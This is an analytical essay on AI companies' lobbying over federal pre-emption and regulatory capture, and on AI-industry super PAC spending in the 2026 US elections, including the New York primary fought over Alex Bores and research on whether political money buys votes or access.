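According to *AI companies’ policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), a critical survey of the companies' positions, every American frontier AI company except Anthropic supported federal pre-emption of state AI laws, even without an adequate federal law to replace them.

So far, that effort has achieved little in Congress. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters then failed to attach a similar measure to a defence bill. In December 2025 Trump instead signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' federal funding. Birhane and colleagues describe the order as banning state AI regulation, but a president can't repeal a state's law. Illinois and California still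 passed further AI laws in 2026.

Pre-emption could also help small developers, who may struggle to follow dozens of different laws, and one good federal law could protect people in states that have none. Pre-empting state laws without replacing them is much harder to defend on those grounds, because it removes existing protections. The 99–1 vote shows that rich companies can lobby openly for something they badly want and still lose. Even so, the order gave them part of what they had failed to get from Congress.

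### Which way capture would push

Most experts who spoke to Wei and colleagues worried about rules that were too weak. *AI companies’ policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* reports that all the American frontier companies opposed strong regulation to some degree, while some supported weaker bills. Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

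*Law Proofing the Future* makes the best case that a weaker rule may be a better one. Gregory Dickinson, the law professor who wrote it, argues that legislators can't predict how a technology will develop, and that rules written for it tend to lock in early mistakes. Ordinary law already covers fraud and negligence, and courts can apply it to AI one case at a time. This works well for harms that courts can put right afterwards, but poorly for a disaster too large for any company to pay for, since courts rule on negligence only after someone has been hurt.

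Other critics fear that the companies want strict rules to keep out smaller rivals. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, goes further and says that big business doesn't need to capture AI regulation because it is the "father of the regulations". Strict rules can hurt smaller rivals more because compliance can take a larger share of their revenue. A law that costs $5 million a year to obey would take 0.1% of annual revenue from a company with $5 billion and 25% from a start-up with $20 million.

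The RAISE Act largely avoids protecting large AI companies from smaller rivals because it exempts developers with less than $500 million in revenue. Only three of Wei and colleagues' interviewees discussed AI companies using regulation against competitors. One thought the idea made no sense when training a model costs a billion dollars, since the cost alone keeps small rivals out. Another said developers weren't seeking this protection because they had yet to turn AI into a successful business. That second reason was sound in early 2024 but no longer holds.

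Ball is wary of a central AI regulator for a different reason. Ball accepts that companies often shape their own rules because regulators defer to their knowledge, but thinks technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors. Ball sees a greater danger in pressure from lawyers and other professionals, who could ask a central regulator to slow AI down or to require a licensed human to check its work. Ball wants elected legislators to decide such disputes in the open, and would leave safety to the competing private certifiers described earlier. Soon after publishing the proposal, Ball joined the White House and helped write its AI plan.

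Hadfield and Clark (2023) concede in *Regulatory Markets*, the paper that inspired Ball's proposal, that private regulators selling their services to AI companies might collude with those companies to evade the government's goals. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so his own company would be a customer of these regulators. Hadfield and Clark respond that a government could watch five or ten private regulators more easily than a thousand developers, provided it had enough money to do so. But Ball himself argues against a central regulator partly because Congress underfunds agencies even when both parties support their work. The agency supervising the private regulators would presumably be underfunded too.

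Ball's objection to a central regulator is also weaker if the regulator's job is narrow. An agency that could only require tests for a few catastrophic dangers would be of little use to lawyers worried about competition from chatbots.

A third group of critics makes the charge against people who want stricter rules. In October 2023 Politico reported that Coefficient Giving was helping to fund fellowships, run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, that placed AI advisers in Congress and federal agencies. Critics said that the fellows would shift attention from present harms to distant catastrophes, and that the licensing some fellows favoured would suit OpenAI and Anthropic, which had ties to the same funder. Horizon said it did not tell its fellows what to think.

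That reply doesn't rule out a selection effect, and companies have the same opportunity to create one. Wei and colleagues cite another Politico report from later that year, which found that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were also funding AI staff in Congress. The former congressional staffer they interviewed thought that extra technical experts sometimes made offices less likely to support the most extreme forms of regulation. Wei was a fellow at RAND, which has received Coefficient's money for AI work, so this research has ties to Coefficient too.

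In both cases, the public evidence establishes only a tie. To show more, a researcher could compare offices that received a funded adviser with offices that applied for one but were turned down. The offices could avoid the problem if Congress paid for enough technical staff. Congress once had an agency for this purpose, the Office of Technology Assessment, but stopped funding it in 1995.

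## AI industry spending in the 2026 US elections

Companies that can't persuade legislators can try to get different ones elected. In 2026 some of the richest people and companies in AI tried this through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. They copied the method from the cryptocurrency industry.

### How Fairshake made an example of its opponents

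Crypto companies and investors funded a super PAC called Fairshake for the 2024 elections. Its strategists raised a very large fund and spent heavily against a few politicians who favoured strict rules for crypto, as a warning to others. The Argument reports that Fairshake spent $40 million against Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, $10 million against Katie Porter, who was running for the Senate in California, and $2 million against Jamaal Bowman, a congressman from New York. All three lost. The industry also supported candidates it favoured in both parties. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) reports that it spent about $10 million apiece helping two Democrats win Senate seats.

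Fairshake took credit for Brown's defeat, but Donald Trump carried Ohio by about 11 percentage points that year, so Brown might have lost anyway. Pro-Israel groups spent several times as much against Bowman as Fairshake did. Fairshake's spending can still influence other legislators if they think it decided these races.

Suppose a committee spends $8 million to defeat one legislator who wrote a strict AI bill, and 19 others quietly drop similar bills. The committee has spent an average of $400,000 per legislator it influenced, but only one of the 20 appears in its spending records.

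### Two networks with opposite aims

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs launched in August 2025, copied Fairshake and shares one of its backers, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network supports light regulation and one national set of AI rules that would override state laws.

Four people gave almost all of the $50.8 million that an AI industry super PAC network raised in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $12.5 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million together. Andreessen and Horowitz later doubled their gifts. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation to an AI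 super PAC* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman has said he gave in a personal capacity and that OpenAI says no outside political group speaks for it.

The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. The company gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with the network, on the condition that nobody spent the money on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

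That condition may not stop the gift from increasing election spending. Suppose a nonprofit has $20 million from other donors and plans to split it evenly between campaigning for laws and helping candidates. If a company then gives it $10 million for the first purpose only, the nonprofit can move all of the original $20 million to elections without breaking its promise. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Public First's nonprofit passed nearly $10 million to an affiliated super PAC. Nobody has shown that any of this was Anthropic's money, but Anthropic's gift could have freed up other donors' money for the transfer. The condition would have more effect if the nonprofit had few other donors.

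Both networks have a Democratic arm and a Republican one. Leading the Future's are called Think Big and American Mission. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a group that wants stricter rules on political money, filed a complaint about them with the Federal Election Commission. Its *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) accuses them of using shell companies to hide how they spend their money. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports that each had sent more than 90% of its spending to two Delaware corporations registered on the same day with mail centres as their addresses. By late October, payments to the two corporations had passed $30 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

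The complaint concerns how the network spent its money. Voters can find out that Andreessen and Brockman funded it, but not which advertising firms and consultants it hired or what it paid them. The allegation remains unproven.

### The New York primary

The biggest fight was in June in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, where the Democratic primary in effect decides who goes to Congress. One candidate was Alex Bores, the state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act. Leading the Future accepted the weaker version of the act that New York adopted, but still opposed Bores for pushing a stronger one.

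Bores's AI backers outspent his AI opponents by a wide margin in all three accounts, though the totals differ. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and that Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge, using federal records, gives $21.3 million for the two networks together, which would put Public First's share nearer $13 million. White's figures imply a total of about $27 million, but they cover every AI and crypto committee that spent in the district.

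Even so, Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had made AI safety part of his own campaign. Leading the Future may have helped to defeat Bores, but the winner did not share the network's views. Public First had spent more and missed its own goal. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Fortune (2026) that Bores's backers had hoped to take credit for electing "a vocal AI regulation champion".

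It is hard to tell how the attack advertisements affected the vote. Bores said afterwards that the spending had raised the profile of AI as an issue, and Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports a claim that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. But Public First was advertising for him at the same time, so one election can't show whether any support he gained came from its advertising or from resentment of Leading the Future's spending.

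Other legislators could reasonably draw opposite lessons from the result. Bores wrote a strict AI bill, faced $8 million in attack spending and lost. He also attracted at least $13 million in support, more than most House candidates could raise. Legislators who write AI safety bills probably can't count on similar support, which would greatly weaken the threat of attack spending. Fortune, using figures compiled by Transformer, reports that committees favouring AI safety had together spent nearly $28 million by late June. About half of that had gone to Bores, so other legislators under attack would have had much less to draw on.

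### Why the published totals differ

Reports of AI money in the 2026 elections range from about $50 million to $250 million. Most of the figures are compatible because they count different things, such as money raised or money spent. NOTUS reports Leading the Future's claim that it and its allies raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, far more than the $50.8 million in its federal filings for the whole year. The larger figure includes nonprofits, which don't have to name their donors as super PACs do. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) gives a later total from the network. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) adds up gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to groups on both sides.

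| Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $50.8 million | Raised by Leading the Future's super PACs in 2025 | Bloomberg Government |
| $125 million | Raised by the same network with its nonprofits, July to December 2025, by its own account | NOTUS |
| Over $140 million | The network's own total up to April 2026 | Axios |
| Over $180 million | Given by AI companies, executives and investors to groups on both sides | Campaign Legal Center |
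| $50.7 million | Spent by the two networks in primaries | Sledge |
| $79 million | Spent by all AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats | White |
| $250 million | Spent by AI and crypto super PACs together | White |

The $79 million is the best measure of what AI super PACs spent to influence who won. White counts $50.2 million of it as helping Democrats and $28.8 million as helping Republicans. The difference probably comes entirely from the fight over Bores rather than from a preference for Democrats, because spending against one Democrat in a primary counts as helping the others. Without the $21.3 million that the two networks spent on that fight, the two parties' totals would be almost equal.

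### A quiet autumn and a bad night

After the primaries, the AI networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, and ended with just over $20 million unspent. White's guide says nearly three quarters of the money went to competitive races, but that figure includes primaries and the much larger sums from crypto.

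Leading the Future spent more on the South Carolina Senate race, where it backed the Republican Darline Graham, than on any other competitive general election. Stan puts the spending at $4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, puts it at nearly $4.1 million. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline" during the campaign.

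Results elsewhere were mixed. Public First spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman from Colorado, and Evans lost his seat. It also spent $960,000 helping Rhett Marques win a Republican primary in Alabama, but Marques lost in November, even though the state had redrawn the district to favour Republicans. In North Carolina, Leading the Future spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout win her Republican primary. A third group, the Guardrails Alliance, then spent $612,000 against her, and she lost.

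Most Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost, but this is weak evidence about the effect of AI money. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and a Republican without AI money would also have had a poor chance in many of these seats. There is better evidence that voters disliked the industry itself. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day, and Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger about data centres helped Democrats win key races.

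The donors had begun to worry before election day. Leading the Future had announced that the Brockmans would give another $25 million in 2026, but in June Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to do so and felt terrible about how much of a distraction the group had become. In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. *AI Has Become a Punching Bag* (Dayen, 2026) reports that even the industry's biggest tycoons were holding back because their money might hurt candidates more than it helped.

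*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) attributes this reversal to pressure from OpenAI's employees. Some of them also said they would pool more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance, which later opposed Buckhout. People who earned their money at the same company were therefore funding both sides of the argument. The employees' pledge was far smaller than Brockman's $25 million, but their objections may have cost Leading the Future another $25 million.

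Besides their unpopularity, the networks may have stayed out of close general elections because they wanted friends in both parties, and trying to take a party's seat risks angering the whole party. In Ohio, the crypto industry's committees spent more than $64 million to stop Democrat Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, and he won. Political Wire's *Crypto Faces a Blue Wave Reckoning* (2026) quotes a Politico report that crypto lobbyists trying to rebuild their relations with Democrats were running into "a wall of resentment".

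Fairshake lost its biggest fight but still said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. According to White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t*, its candidates won all 74 races in which they were already the favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Someone who backed the same 74 favourites and tossed a coin in the other 18 races would have picked the winner in 83 of the 92 on average, or 90%. A high win rate is therefore no evidence that a super PAC can decide elections.

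### What researchers know about political money

*Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) asks why companies don't give far more if donations buy policy. Candidates, parties and interest groups spent about $3 billion on the 2000 elections, while the federal government spent nearly $2 trillion a year and its rules affected much of the rest of the economy.

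Ansolabehere and his colleagues found that most of the money came from individuals, not companies, and that people gave more as their incomes rose. They concluded that donating is mainly a way of taking part in politics rather than an investment. They also reviewed about 40 studies of donations and votes in Congress. In roughly three quarters of cases, donations had no statistically significant effect or seemed to push votes in the opposite direction from what donors wanted.

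AI money fits very well with the puzzle of why companies spend so little on politics when they have so much to gain. At this year's rate, American companies spend more on data centres in an hour than the $79 million AI super PACs spent on the whole election. If that amount could reliably have bought a friendly Congress, somebody would surely have spent ten times as much. Altman's remark suggests the same.

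"Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?" (2003) explains donations as a form of political participation, which fits AI industry spending less well. At the time, most donors gave small amounts within legal limits, and super PACs didn't exist until after the Supreme Court's Citizens United decision in 2010. Leading the Future depends on a few people who gave $12.5 million or more and have a large financial interest in AI law. Their gifts are hard to see as ordinary participation, although some of them no doubt also believe that strict rules would be bad for the country. The same goes for donors to Public First, some of whom own shares in Anthropic and also sincerely fear an AI catastrophe.

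Money may also buy access to officials, which doesn't show up in votes. Kalla and Broockman tested this in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), a randomised field experiment. A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet local members who had donated to campaigns, and told a randomly chosen group of the offices about the donations. Those offices made senior officials available three to four times as often as the offices that thought the visitors were ordinary constituents.

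This is good evidence that a reputation for giving money helps people get access to politicians. It doesn't show that anyone changed a vote or a bill as a result. The visitors were also ordinary donors, whereas a super PAC can't give money to a candidate. But a politician will usually know who paid for millions of dollars of helpful advertising, so the effect on access could be at least as large.

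This makes the spending on safe seats easier to understand. Think Big spent more than $700,000 supporting Dan Koh in a Massachusetts primary in which he was already ahead by 15 to 20 points. The money was unlikely to change the result, but it could help Think Big get a meeting with Koh. White thinks such spending buys or rewards loyalty. The experiment makes it plausible that it buys loyalty, but nobody has yet compared how members of the new Congress treat their AI donors and everyone else. Members don't have to publish their schedules, so a researcher would probably need to run a new experiment.

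### Three effects that nobody has measured

The losses in November are reasonable evidence that AI companies can't simply buy seats, especially when voters know who is paying. In New York, more AI money also backed the other side. But the Fairshake method is mainly meant to influence legislators whom the committee never has to attack, and the election results don't show how those legislators reacted.

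Researchers could look for deterrence by comparing the AI bills that legislators sponsor before and after June 2026. If fear of an attack matters, sponsorship should fall further among legislators who expect a contested primary than among those who are retiring. State legislators would be the most interesting to study, because Bores was one, much American AI law comes from the states, and many state legislators hope to run for Congress. Brown's victory may have made the threat less frightening, but Leading the Future's remaining $20 million could still fund two more campaigns the size of the one against Bores.

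Either network, or neither, could end up with better access to lawmakers. Leading the Future helped some Democrats who will now be in the majority, but it also spent millions trying to keep a Senate seat in Republican hands. Public First is closer to the new majority on regulation, but if its donors get more meetings than other people who want strict AI laws, that will deserve as much suspicion as access for Andreessen or Brockman.

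The third unknown is what happens to ideas that no AI company supports. A race between candidates backed by Anthropic's allies and OpenAI's investors gives voters a real choice about safety testing and state laws, but it may not give them one about a tax on AI computation, which Schneier and Sanders want, or a halt to frontier development, which PauseAI wants. Rival companies can disagree on most questions and still keep such proposals out of a campaign. Comparing the positions of the candidates Public First supported with Anthropic's own could test this. If Public First often backed candidates who wanted rules that Anthropic opposes, there would be less reason to worry that Anthropic's money limits the debate.
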